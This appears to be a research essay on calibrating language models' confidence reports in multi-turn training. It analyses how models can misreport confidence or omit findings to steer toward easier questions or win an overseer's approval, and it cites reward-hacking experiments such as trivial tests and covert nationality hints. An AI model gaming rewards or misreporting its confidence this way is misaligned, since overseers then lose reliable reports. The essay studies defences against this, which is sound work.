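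The UK government's AI Security Institute lists this problem in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. If reporting a probability changes it, the institute asks, "what do we want to incentivise?" Accuracy alone can't answer this for the bank or the startup, because someone has to decide which outcome is better. Only one report, 0.6, is accurate for the engineer, but it combines the agent's ability with her tendency to help. To decide whether to help, she needs to know that the agent's probability of success is 0.4 without her help and 0.9 with it.

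## Reports that change which question comes next

A report can affect later rewards even if it doesn't change the outcome it predicts, because people often use the confidence a model has just stated to decide what to ask next. In the opening conversation, for example, the model's reported confidence in the diagnosis determined whether the user asked for a routine test or a search through the log files.

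### How far the best report moves

Suppose the model believes its current answer is right with probability q, and it reports c. Write V(c) for the reward it expects from all later questions if it reports c now and does its best from then on. With the Brier reward, its expected total is

G(q) − (c − q)² + V(c).

The first term doesn't depend on the report. The other two have a combined slope of −2(c − q) + V′(c), where V′(c) is how fast the future reward rises with the report. If V is smooth and the best report is not 0 or 1, this slope is zero at the best report, so

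c − q = V′(c)/2.

The model overstates its confidence if higher reports lead to questions with higher expected reward, and understates it if lower reports do. As with performative predictions, even a very slight influence on which question comes next changes the best report. For other strictly proper rules, s(c), the steepness of the reward, replaces the 2 in the shift V′(c)/2. With the log reward, the shift is V′(c) · c(1 − c).

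Suppose the user in the opening conversation asks for the routine test with probability c and for the search otherwise. The model would succeed at these with probabilities 0.95 and 0.5, so its expected scores on them are 0.9525 and 0.75. The slope of V is the difference, 0.2025, which puts the best report about 0.10 above the model's belief. The model gains only 0.01 in total by reporting 0.80 instead of 0.70. But if the user's choice determined the difficulty of the next ten questions, the slope would be ten times as large, and the best report would be 1 whatever the model believed.

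We derived this formula for conversations, but Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, found the same relation for a single report. Their agent states its confidence in an action, and a human overseer uses the report to decide whether the agent may act alone. The agent earns a proper score plus a reward for acting, and that reward takes the place of V(c). They prove that if the chance of approval depends on the report at all, honesty is no longer the best policy for some beliefs.

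Lovén and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomised policies under the Brier reward, training by gradual adjustment moves an honest agent away from honesty even if the agent doesn't plan. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect, because halving an exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of reports an overseer needs to notice it.

### When a cut-off decides the next question

Many people act on a confidence report only if it passes some cut-off. Suppose an examiner gives a model an adaptive quiz, and the model's true confidence in its current answer is 0.7. If it reports 0.6 or more, the examiner asks a hard question next, which the model has a 0.5 chance of getting right. If it reports less than 0.6, he asks an easy one, which it has a 0.95 chance of getting right.

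| Report | Expected reward now | Next question | Expected reward next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 0.790 | Hard | 0.750 | 1.540 |
| 0.59 | 0.778 | Easy | 0.953 | 1.730 |

The lower report reduces the reward on the first answer by 0.012 and increases it on the second by about 0.20. The model gains here by understating its confidence, rather than overstating it as in the opening conversation, because this examiner asks harder questions when the model reports higher confidence. Switching to the log reward doesn't help, because the misreport would then lose 0.026 on the first answer and gain 0.49 on the second.

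A misreport that leads to the easy question benefits the model if it is smaller than 0.45, because its square is then below 0.2025. Even a model that is certain of its answer gains by reporting 0.59. Every model with a belief of 0.6 or more therefore reports just under 0.6, so the examiner never asks the hard question and can't tell a model that is certain from one whose belief is only 0.6.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that no finite weight on the proper score solves this problem. If crossing a cut-off brings a benefit b, and the score has weight η, a misreport of size d leaves the model better off whenever b > ηd². In the quiz, scoring the first report with a weight of 100 would make the model report most beliefs honestly, but it would still understate a belief between 0.60 and about 0.645.

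The examiner could also hide the cut-off. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that this reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. If the model thinks every cut-off from 0 to 1 is equally likely, V has a slope of −0.2025, and the model understates almost every belief by 0.10. Its reports still rise with its beliefs, so the examiner learns much more from them than if every report were 0.59. However, users may not want to blur their cut-offs. Lovén and colleagues prove that under some conditions a sharp cut-off is the overseer's best approval rule, even though it leads the agent to exaggerate.

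Zhou and colleagues also tested how language models respond to a cut-off. In each of 200 web-search tasks, six agents proposed material, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept each agent's proposal fixed and asked the same model for its confidence under different descriptions of the payoff.

| Payoff described to the model | Average rise in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off |
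|---|---|---|
| A benefit for being selected | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier reward | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The rise is relative to the confidence agents reported when neutrally asked to state it again. A proper score therefore reduced the exaggeration, but about half of the agents still exaggerated enough to change the selection. The prompt explicitly offered agents a payoff for being selected, rather than an easier question. The experiment shows that models can respond to such an incentive, but not how often training would teach them to find one themselves.

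### Easy questions, useful information and longer conversations

A model can gain from the next turn in several ways, such as by getting an easier question in the quiz. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes the same incentive for human forecasters who choose their own questions. Suppose a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier reward. A forecaster with an average of 0.91 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering it would lower her expected average. A model in a conversation usually can't skip a question, but it may be able to influence which one the user asks.

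Adding a reward for correct answers keeps a model from failing on purpose, but it also strengthens this incentive to avoid hard questions. Under the Brier reward alone, a model earns the same on a question it is sure to get wrong as on one it is sure to get right. Under RLCR, an honest model's expected reward is q² per question, which is 0.90 for the easy question and 0.25 for the hard one. The gain from steering rises from 0.20 to 0.65, while the false report of 0.59 still lowers the expected reward by only 0.012.

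A report can also lead the user to share information. Suppose the next question is whether a second fix will work, and the model's belief is 0.5. If the user pastes in a log file, this belief will move to 0.1 or 0.9, which raises the expected Brier reward from 0.75 to 0.91. If he pastes the file only when the model sounds unsure, a model with a belief of 0.7 on the current question gains by reporting 0.59. The next question is no easier, but the model can forecast its answer better. The user may benefit too, although he has to rely on a false report in the meantime.

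The model could ask for the file. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to ask users useful questions. It rewards each question for the information it brings immediately, plus a lookahead value, which is the average result of several sampled continuations. A penalty for each turn discourages long conversations. Future reward is useful here because a question is neither true nor false, so the reward can't make it less accurate. The same lookahead value, added to the reward for a confidence report, would act as V(c) and move the report away from the model's belief.

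The choice of scoring rule affects how much a model gains from information. Neyman points out that some strictly proper rules encourage research that takes effort more than others do. A trainer who picks a rule because it encourages research may also strengthen the model's incentive to use false reports to get information out of users.

Finally, a report can end the conversation or prolong it. As with the monitor that halts doubtful attempts, the model gains by prolonging the conversation if each extra question adds to its total reward, and by ending it if each one subtracts. Suppose the user leaves if the model reports 0.8 or more and otherwise asks the hard question. With the reward 1 − (c − y)², a model with a belief of 0.85 can report 0.79, losing 0.004 on the first answer but gaining 0.75 from the extra question.

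Li and Libgober found a related problem in paying a forecaster for research that nobody else can observe. If the reward for having found nothing rises over time, the forecaster can profit by stopping work and misreporting, which they call a "shirk-and-lie" deviation. The schemes that motivate the most effort therefore let this reward fall.

### Steering with honest reports

A model can also influence the next question through its answers. Suppose that under RLCR it can give either an answer that is right with probability 0.7 and leads to the hard question, or one that is right with probability 0.6 and leads to the easy question. If it reports its confidence honestly throughout, its expected total reward is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 with the first answer and 0.36 + 0.90 = 1.26 with the second. To maximize total reward, it therefore gives the answer less likely to be right and honestly reports 0.6.

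The model can sometimes steer the user's next question without being penalized. For example, it could diagnose the crash correctly but leave out a second, more puzzling error it noticed in the logs. The user won't ask about an error he hasn't heard of, and the omission doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

Measures of calibration can't detect either kind of steering, because 60% of the answers reported at 0.6 are still right. The model's average score even improves. Correcting only the confidence reports would not fix this, so a trainer needs to remove the gain from reaching one question instead of another.

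### Questions that ignore the report

The simplest remedy is to choose all the questions before the conversation starts. V(c) is then the same for every report, so its slope is zero. The summed score that Raghu and colleagues propose is strictly proper for the same reason. A fixed list also prevents the model from gaining by using its answers to steer which questions come next. The trainer can still draw each question at random, as long as its probability doesn't depend on anything the model has written.

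A list of prepared questions works well for a test but poorly for a conversation. Once a user learns that a configuration file caused the crash, he has little use for a prepared question about the network. A model trained only on such lists would also get no practice with follow-up questions that depend on its answers.

Research on decision markets offers a more flexible remedy. In these markets, which Robin Hanson proposed, experts predict the outcome of each of several possible actions. The decision maker then chooses one, and the market can score only the predictions about that action. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always chooses the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the only best policy for all the predictions.

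Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, restore the incentive for honest reports with two changes. The decision maker gives every action some chance of selection, and she divides each score by the probability with which she chose the action she took. They compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions he is less likely to grade, unless he weights each question in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked.

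Their method carries over to the quiz. Suppose that after a report of 0.6 or more, the examiner asks the hard question with probability 0.9 and the easy one with probability 0.1. After a lower report, he reverses these probabilities. With the scores divided by the probabilities, the model expects

0.9 × (0.75/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.9525/0.1) = 0.75 + 0.9525 = 1.7025

after a high report. The probabilities cancel, so it expects the same after a low one. It then does best to report 0.7, while the examiner can still usually ask the question he prefers.

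The examiner must occasionally ask unwanted questions. Chen and colleagues prove that every action in a decision market must have a positive probability, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an action that the decision maker never takes. Unlikely actions also lead to extreme rewards, and this variation makes training noisy. The score for a question with a 1% probability is multiplied by 100, and the possible reward grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. These factors multiply over a conversation, so if a model receives three follow-ups in a row that each had a 10% probability, its last score is multiplied by 1,000.

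The model doesn't need to know the probabilities when it reports. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only have to trust that every option is possible. The trainer must know them, but real users don't choose from a list with known probabilities. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad action at random. This objection is weaker for follow-up questions, since an unsuitable question in training does much less harm than an unsuitable investment.

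There is some evidence that learning systems can use such scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that held different information and reported probabilities to a shared decision maker. Trained with strictly proper decision scores, the agents learned to solve a problem in which the best action depends on the circumstances. The simulations involved one choice at a time, not conversations.

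Chen and colleagues also consider asking an expert to recommend an action and paying him a share of the profit. The decision maker can then always follow his advice, without choosing at random. A trainer could similarly let the model propose the next question and reward it according to how useful the question turns out to be. But she would have to measure usefulness, which is harder than checking an answer.

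### Subtracting what each question is worth

A trainer can leave the way questions are chosen unchanged and instead adjust the reward attached to each question. Boutilier studied a similar problem, in which an expert has a stake in a decision. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that only payments of this form make honesty optimal.

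In the quiz, the model's stake is the reward it expects from the next question. The trainer can remove that stake by subtracting a reference score from the reward for each follow-up. The reference score is the average reward an honest model would get on that question, which is 0.75 for the hard question and 0.9525 for the easy one. An honest model then averages zero on both, so it has no incentive to favor either. The table compares this with the other schemes.

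| Scheme | Expected total for 0.70 (honest) | Expected total for 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier reward | 1.540 | 1.730 |
| Random follow-up, score divided by its probability | 2.493 | 2.480 |
| Exact reference scores | 0.790 | 0.778 |
| Reference forecaster that gives the easy question 0.75 | 0.790 | 0.818 |

With exact reference scores, the misreport brings no gain and still reduces the reward by 0.012. The model also gains nothing by prolonging the conversation, ending it early or choosing an answer because of the question it leads to. If the reward includes a correctness term, as in RLCR, the reference must include it too.

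When the user can share information, exact subtraction removes the model's incentive to ask for it. After the user pastes in the log file, the model's expected score on the second fix rises from 0.75 to 0.91, so the exact reference also rises to 0.91. The model then gains nothing by misreporting to get the file, but it also gains nothing by asking for it. The trainer would have to reward useful questions separately.

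The reference scores are harder to find because they depend on the model's knowledge. In a simulated conversation, the trainer can run each follow-up many times from the same point and average the model's scores. Calculating the reference from the model's own confidence on the follow-up would create a new reason to misreport. If the trainer subtracts 1 − c(1 − c), where c is the model's report, a model with belief q maximizes its expected score by reporting q/2 + 0.25. With a belief of 0.95, it would report 0.725, because reporting less confidence lowers the reference.

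### Where the reference is weakest

Another option is to use a second forecaster as the reference. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes the relative Brier score, the difference between a forecaster's score and the combined forecast's score on the same question. This partly adjusts for difficulty, because a question that is hard for everyone worsens both scores.

However, the model still gains from questions on which the reference forecaster makes large errors. Suppose the model honestly reports q and the reference forecaster reports r. The model expects G(q), the reference forecaster expects G(q) − (r − q)², and the difference is

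(r − q)².

Each question is thus worth the reference forecaster's squared error on it. In the last row of the table, the reference forecaster correctly gives the hard question 0.5 but gives the easy one only 0.75. The easy question is then worth (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04 and the hard one is worth nothing, so reporting 0.59 still yields a gain, though it has fallen from 0.19 to 0.028.

The incentive reverses if the reference forecaster is wrong about the hard question instead. Suppose it gives that question 0.8 and is right about the easy one. The hard question is then worth 0.09, and a model whose belief is 0.55 gains by reporting 0.6.

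Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the same problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, using a market about two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for B. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, who is less likely to finish on time, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the forecast for A.

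Boutilier shows how much harm an inexact reference can do. If each estimate is off by at most δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, which limits the misreport to √(2δ) under the Brier reward. This limit shrinks slowly as the reference improves. Reference errors of 0.01 still allow a misreport of 0.14, and guaranteeing reports within 0.01 would require reference scores accurate to 0.00005. But a rational expert misreports only when doing so changes the decision, and the limit means this can happen only near the cut-off. If the cut-off is well chosen, the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options there, so a wrong decision does little harm.

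Zhou and colleagues tested subtraction with the language models from their selection experiment. They gave each model a tool that listed its expected payoff for every possible report and let the model choose. With the Brier reward alone, reports differed from the models' initial confidence by an average of 0.325, and 75.3% crossed the cut-off. After the researchers subtracted the benefit of selection, the average difference fell to 0.007 and the share that crossed fell to 2.1%.

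These results are encouraging, but the researchers could subtract the benefit exactly because they had set it themselves. A trainer who has to estimate what a follow-up question is worth to a model will always leave some of the benefit in place. The researchers warn that with a sharp cut-off, even a small remaining benefit can make agents near the cut-off misreport again.

Another scheme charged each agent for the loss its selection caused to the agents it displaced. This reduced the share that crossed to 0.8%, but the selection matched the one based on the models' initial confidence in only 85.5% of tasks, compared with 92.5% for plain subtraction.

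### Two forecasters with the same knowledge

The reference forecaster's errors disappear if it has as much information as the model. Hudson's joint scoring rule, which gives each forecaster its own score minus the other's, comes close to this. When both forecasters report the true probabilities, each scores zero on every question, however hard it is.

Hudson proves that this holds even when forecasts determine what the forecasters must predict next. Suppose a user wants to find the best of 1,024 possible actions. He splits them into two halves, asks both forecasters what would happen if he chose from each half, keeps the better half and repeats, so he needs only ten comparisons. A false early forecast could make later comparisons easier, but it would do so equally for both forecasters, so neither gains. The result requires a score with no constant added, because otherwise a forecaster could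 gain by changing the number of rounds.

Hudson also proves that this kind of competition is necessary. A scoring rule that treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike can guarantee that the user finds his preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it only if the forecasters' scores always add up to a constant. A trainer is therefore unlikely to get this guarantee by accident. With two forecasters, the user can also limit random choices to actions he finds acceptable and still give both a strict incentive to be honest about those actions, whereas with one he would have to include the bad actions too.

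In a conversation, the two forecasters could be copies of one model that predict whether the same answer is right. The copy that wrote the answer may still have information that the other lacks, such as a doubtful step in its reasoning, and this advantage will vary by topic. That copy would then gain by steering the user towards topics where its advantage is larger, as it would with any other imperfect reference. Showing both copies the same reasoning reduces the advantage.

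The trainer should also hide each copy's earlier reports from the other. Otherwise one copy could mislead the other about the next question and benefit from the error, as Alice does with Bob in a prediction market. Hudson's small networks stayed accurate even when they made somewhat different predictions, but they faced only one choice at a time, so they had no earlier reports to exploit.

All these remedies change the questions or their rewards. A trainer can instead leave both unchanged and have the learning algorithm assign credit so that later rewards don't reinforce earlier reports.

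## Training that rewards each report only for its own score

A reward scheme can fail to teach a model to steer toward easier questions through its confidence reports, even when doing so would raise its total reward. Training changes a model only through credit assignment, the part of the learning algorithm that decides which outputs a reward reinforces. If a trainer reinforces each report only with its own score, a higher score on an easier next question does not reinforce the report that led to it.

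### Two updates for the same conversation

Suppose a model answers two questions in a conversation and earns a Brier reward for its confidence in each answer. Write q for its belief that the first answer is right, π(c) for the probability that its first report is c, and V(c) for the average reward on the second report after that. A standard training algorithm samples many conversations and adjusts the model's parameters after each one by

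credit × ∇log π(c).

Here ∇log π(c) is the direction that makes the report c more probable, and the credit sets the size of the step. Averaged over all the reports the model might give, the update is the sum of ∇π(c) times the average credit that follows c. The trainer can choose between two kinds of credit:

- Total reward: Σ ∇π(c) · [G(q) − (c − q)² + V(c)]
- Own score: Σ ∇π(c) · [G(q) − (c − q)²]

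The probabilities of all the reports add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0, and G(q) drops out of both sums. With own-score credit, only the squared error remains, so training favours the honest report. Total credit also leaves V(c), so training favours reports that lead to high-scoring questions.

In the adaptive quiz, an honest report of 0.70 leads to the hard question and a false report of 0.59 leads to the easy one. Suppose the model gives each report half of the time, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of honesty to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average update to θ is then 0.25 times the difference in credit:

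- Total reward: 0.25 × (1.540 − 1.730) = −0.048
- Own score: 0.25 × (0.790 − 0.778) = 0.003

The total reward pushes the model towards the false report about sixteen times as strongly as the report's own score pushes it towards honesty.

Even if later rewards are given less weight, the false report in the quiz still earns a higher weighted total unless the second score is multiplied by a factor γ below about 0.06.

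The same change removes the incentive to steer with answers, as long as each answer also gets credit only for its own turn. In the earlier RLCR example, the answer with a 0.7 chance of being right then gets more credit than the answer that has a 0.6 chance but leads to an easier question.

### Which versions of GRPO reward steering

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version of the group-based training described earlier. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is the credit given to every token in the response.

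In a conversation with several turns, GRPO usually treats the whole trajectory as one response. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how it adds up the rewards from all the turns and assigns the same advantage to each turn. The advantage for the first confidence report therefore depends partly on the reward from the second question.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that rewards each reasoning step, which did better on mathematics than the version with one reward per response. But the per-step version credits each token with the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps, so the first report still gets credit for everything that follows, and only the last report gets credit for itself alone. The table shows the average credit for the first report in the quiz, before the algorithm compares it with the group.

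| Credit assignment | Rewards credited to the first report | Report of 0.70 | Report of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Both scores | 1.540 | 1.730 |
| Own step and later steps | Both scores | 1.540 | 1.730 |
| Own score only | First score | 0.790 | 0.778 |

Newer methods try to measure each step's contribution more precisely. *ProAS* (2026) criticises GRPO for updating every step in a trajectory by the same amount, however useful the step was. *Back to the Definition* (2026) merges several trajectories into one graph to estimate how much each step adds to later reward. Crediting an action for later reward makes sense, because the action may prepare for a later one. For a confidence report, however, a better estimate of how much it adds to later reward is a better estimate of V(c), so these methods could make steering easier to learn.

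Own-score credit becomes noisier in later turns. By the second turn, some conversations in a group have reached the easy question and others the hard one. Any report on the easy question will tend to score above the group's average, whether or not it is honest. This doesn't favour one report over another on average. A trainer can reduce the noise by sampling several reports from the same point in a conversation and comparing only those.

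### Taking the outcome as given

When each report is rewarded only for its own score, the reward excludes the report's effect on later questions but still includes its effect on the event it predicts. In the sales example, the chance of meeting the target after a forecast of c is f(c) = 0.42 + 0.3c, so reinforcement learning would still favour a forecast of 0.675 over the accurate one, 0.6.

The derivative of the expected Brier reward shows why:

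2(f(c) − c) + f′(c)(2c − 1).

The first term moves the report towards the probability that follows it. The second comes from the report's influence on the event. A learning procedure that treats the observed outcome as fixed data leaves out the second term, so it stops only where f(c) = c.

A report is performatively stable if no other report would score better if the event's probability were held at the value this report produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several procedures that reach or approach these points under suitable conditions.

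In repeated retraining, the trainer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and replaces the forecast with the one that would have scored best on those outcomes. In the sales example, the forecast moves from 0.675 to 0.623, then 0.607, then 0.602. Repeated gradient descent moves only part of the way toward the best-scoring forecast each time. This difference matters when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. If f(c) = 1 − c, retraining that starts at 0.7 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, while small gradient steps settle at 0.5.

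Oesterheld and colleagues get similar results for learners whose regret (how much better they could have scored) grows slowly. They also show that the equilibrium price in a prediction market is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market.

None of these procedures searches for the fixed point with the highest score, so the starting forecast can determine which one they reach. In the bank-run example, retraining from a forecast of 0.55 leads to 0.1, and retraining from 0.65 leads to 0.9. The newspaper's AI has no incentive to cause a run in either case, but an arbitrary starting point may still produce one.

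A trainer could apply the same idea to a model that writes its confidence as text. Once she knows the outcome, she can compute what every possible report would have scored on it and reinforce each report according to that score. This requires no extra conversations and stops training from favouring a report because of the outcome it brought about.

### Separating the report from the answer

In many training methods, one reward reinforces both the confidence report and the text around it. *CALIBER* has the model report its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers, then adds together the rewards for both reports, the answer and the format, so the first report can get credit for a later success. The researchers found it difficult to optimise all the rewards together from the start, so they begin by training only the first report and the format.

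Ma and colleagues instead split each response in two, rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the confidence report only for calibration. They argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. If the model tends to report higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, reinforcing right answers also reinforces high confidence.

When Ma and colleagues removed the split and gave the whole response one reward, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. RLCR, which also gives the whole response one reward, had an accuracy of 56.5% in the same comparison but a calibration error of only 0.139. A shared reward therefore does not always raise calibration error this much, and the large increase may come partly from Ma and colleagues' own confidence reward, which is not a proper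 scoring rule.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, similarly give separate credit to the confidence report and the answer, for a model that states its confidence first. Because the report comes first, a model that has reported low confidence could make the report accurate by answering wrongly. With separate credit, the answer's reward does not depend on whether it matches the report. Li and colleagues also warn against training accuracy first and calibration afterwards, because the model may then refuse or evade questions to improve its calibration. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with their method on mathematics alone reduced its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

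Separate credit is harder to arrange for an agent, because an early action may deserve credit for a success many steps later. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* gives every step the advantage

(Y − average Y) + (r − average r),

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and r is the reward for that step alone, mainly for its confidence report. The averages are taken over attempts at the same task. No report gets credit for the calibration of later reports. If r is the Brier reward with a weight of 1, this also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, however long the task is. Each action is credited with one success reward and one Brier reward, which is the safe ratio from RLCR.

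However, the action and the report at each step share this advantage, so the report also gets credit for the final success. This credit just adds noise if nobody acts on the report, but it biases the report if somebody does. In the earlier example of the engineer who helps a doubtful agent, the combined credit favours a report of 0.45, and the Brier reward alone favours 0.575. Only the Brier reward with the outcome treated as fixed favours the accurate report, 0.6.

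Even then, the agent could learn to sound doubtful in the text around the number, because the reward for success still reinforces that text. The separation is also incomplete because both kinds of credit adjust the same parameters.

### Tests of myopic training

The best evidence that this kind of credit assignment prevents steering comes from experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reinforce each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. They prove that this training removes the incentive that ordinary reinforcement learning creates to control future states or rewards.

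In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The trainers rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, and the program for the share of those tests it passed. This resembles the adaptive quiz because the model's first response could make its second task easier.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards but myopic credit, the model earned less during training but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

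In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. Changing only the nationality in an application then made the model's decisions much less accurate. Under myopic training, the change had no such effect.

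The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026) summarised the original data from neural networks trained on this task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of attempts and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Myopic training with perfect approval led to camera-blocking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

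The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a summary on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden hints about nationality returned, because this "approval" again rewarded the summary for its consequences. Similarly, a trainer who "approves" a confidence report by simulating the rest of the conversation and adding up the scores puts V(c) back into the reward.

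Heath also replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. None of these agents blocked the camera often. The best was never observed hacking, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. They may have been too poorly trained to hack, so the results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

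None of these agents reported confidence, so the experiments support the method only by analogy. Myopic training also can't prevent hacks that take a single step. A model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs, or fail on purpose if doing so increases its confidence reward.

This training may also be slow to undo steering that a model has already learned. In the quiz, own-score credit pushes the model only weakly towards honesty. Hudson found that training two forecasters against each other eliminated learned manipulation faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive to manipulate.

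### How selection can restore the incentive

Even when a trainer assigns credit correctly, choosing which model to keep can reward steering. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their performance by changing the data they would see later. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

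One of their tests was a repeated game in which cooperating costs an agent half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its present reward should never learn to cooperate, and a basic learning algorithm passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent was still trained only on its present reward, but agents that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied.

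The same could happen with confidence reports. A developer might train several models with own-score credit and keep the one with the highest average Brier reward in free conversation. In the quiz, an honest model averages 0.770 per report and one that happens to understate its confidence averages 0.865, so she would keep the second. She can avoid this by comparing the models on a fixed list of questions.

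Hidden incentives can also be revealed without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when its reward was high anyway. This inflated the algorithm's estimate of the immediate value of cooperating. A trainer could make a similar mistake by estimating the value of low reports from an average over many conversations. If a model that understates its confidence keeps getting easy questions, its low reports will appear to score well.

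Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from each investment. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where learners could change which users stayed and what they liked to read. A trainer could similarly have different models answer successive questions in a conversation, but a model selected this way could still benefit from conversations that its own copies had steered.

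### The cost of ignoring the future

Own-score credit also removes the reward for gathering information. In an earlier example, a log file from the user raises the model's expected Brier reward on its next answer from 0.75 to 0.91. Under own-score credit, the request for the file gets no credit for this gain of 0.16. If the request takes effort or carries a penalty for the extra turn, training will discourage it.

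The problem is worse if the model must choose between answering now and asking a question first. If a turn without a report receives zero reward, the constant in the reward formula determines which option the model learns to choose, much as it determined whether an agent gained by prolonging an attempt. With 1 − (c − y)², the model learns not to ask, and with −(c − y)², it learns to ask even when the reply would provide no information.

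A longer horizon would reward useful questions, but in the quiz, counting just one more score is enough to reward a false report. The trainer can instead credit parts of the same turn separately, reinforcing a question according to how much it improves the next forecast and the confidence report only according to its own score. The model could still learn to ask questions that lead to easy topics, so she would have to measure the improvement on a forecast she chose before the model asked.

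Alternatively, an overseer could judge whether a question seems useful before seeing the reply. This avoids rewarding the model for consequences that nobody foresaw, but it gives no credit for a good question whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method generally loses performance in a similar way. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

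## Experiments with confidence over many steps

Experiments on confidence over many steps take two main approaches. Some train a model to state its own confidence and reward it for its reports, which could in principle reward misreporting. Others leave the model unchanged and fit a separate calibrator, a small program that learns to predict success from recorded attempts. The calibrator's predictions can't change the recorded outcomes, so its training doesn't reward misleading predictions.

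### Training an agent to predict its own success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara rewarded an agent at every step for predicting whether its attempt would succeed. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks from three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At each step, it wrote an action and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The main reward for each report was the Brier reward, computed from the final outcome.

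In the first experiments, the agent learned from recorded attempts instead of playing the games. Hathidara recorded the untrained model attempting each game once, then asked the model in training for an action and a confidence at each recorded step. The model in training also earned rewards for repeating the recorded action and following the format. The table gives the AUROC of several predictors for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

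| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| How sure the untrained model was of its next words | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

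After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. But in two of the three simulations, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained reports did. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. After adjustment for step number and output length, the trained reports still contained information about success, whereas the untrained reports were close to chance.

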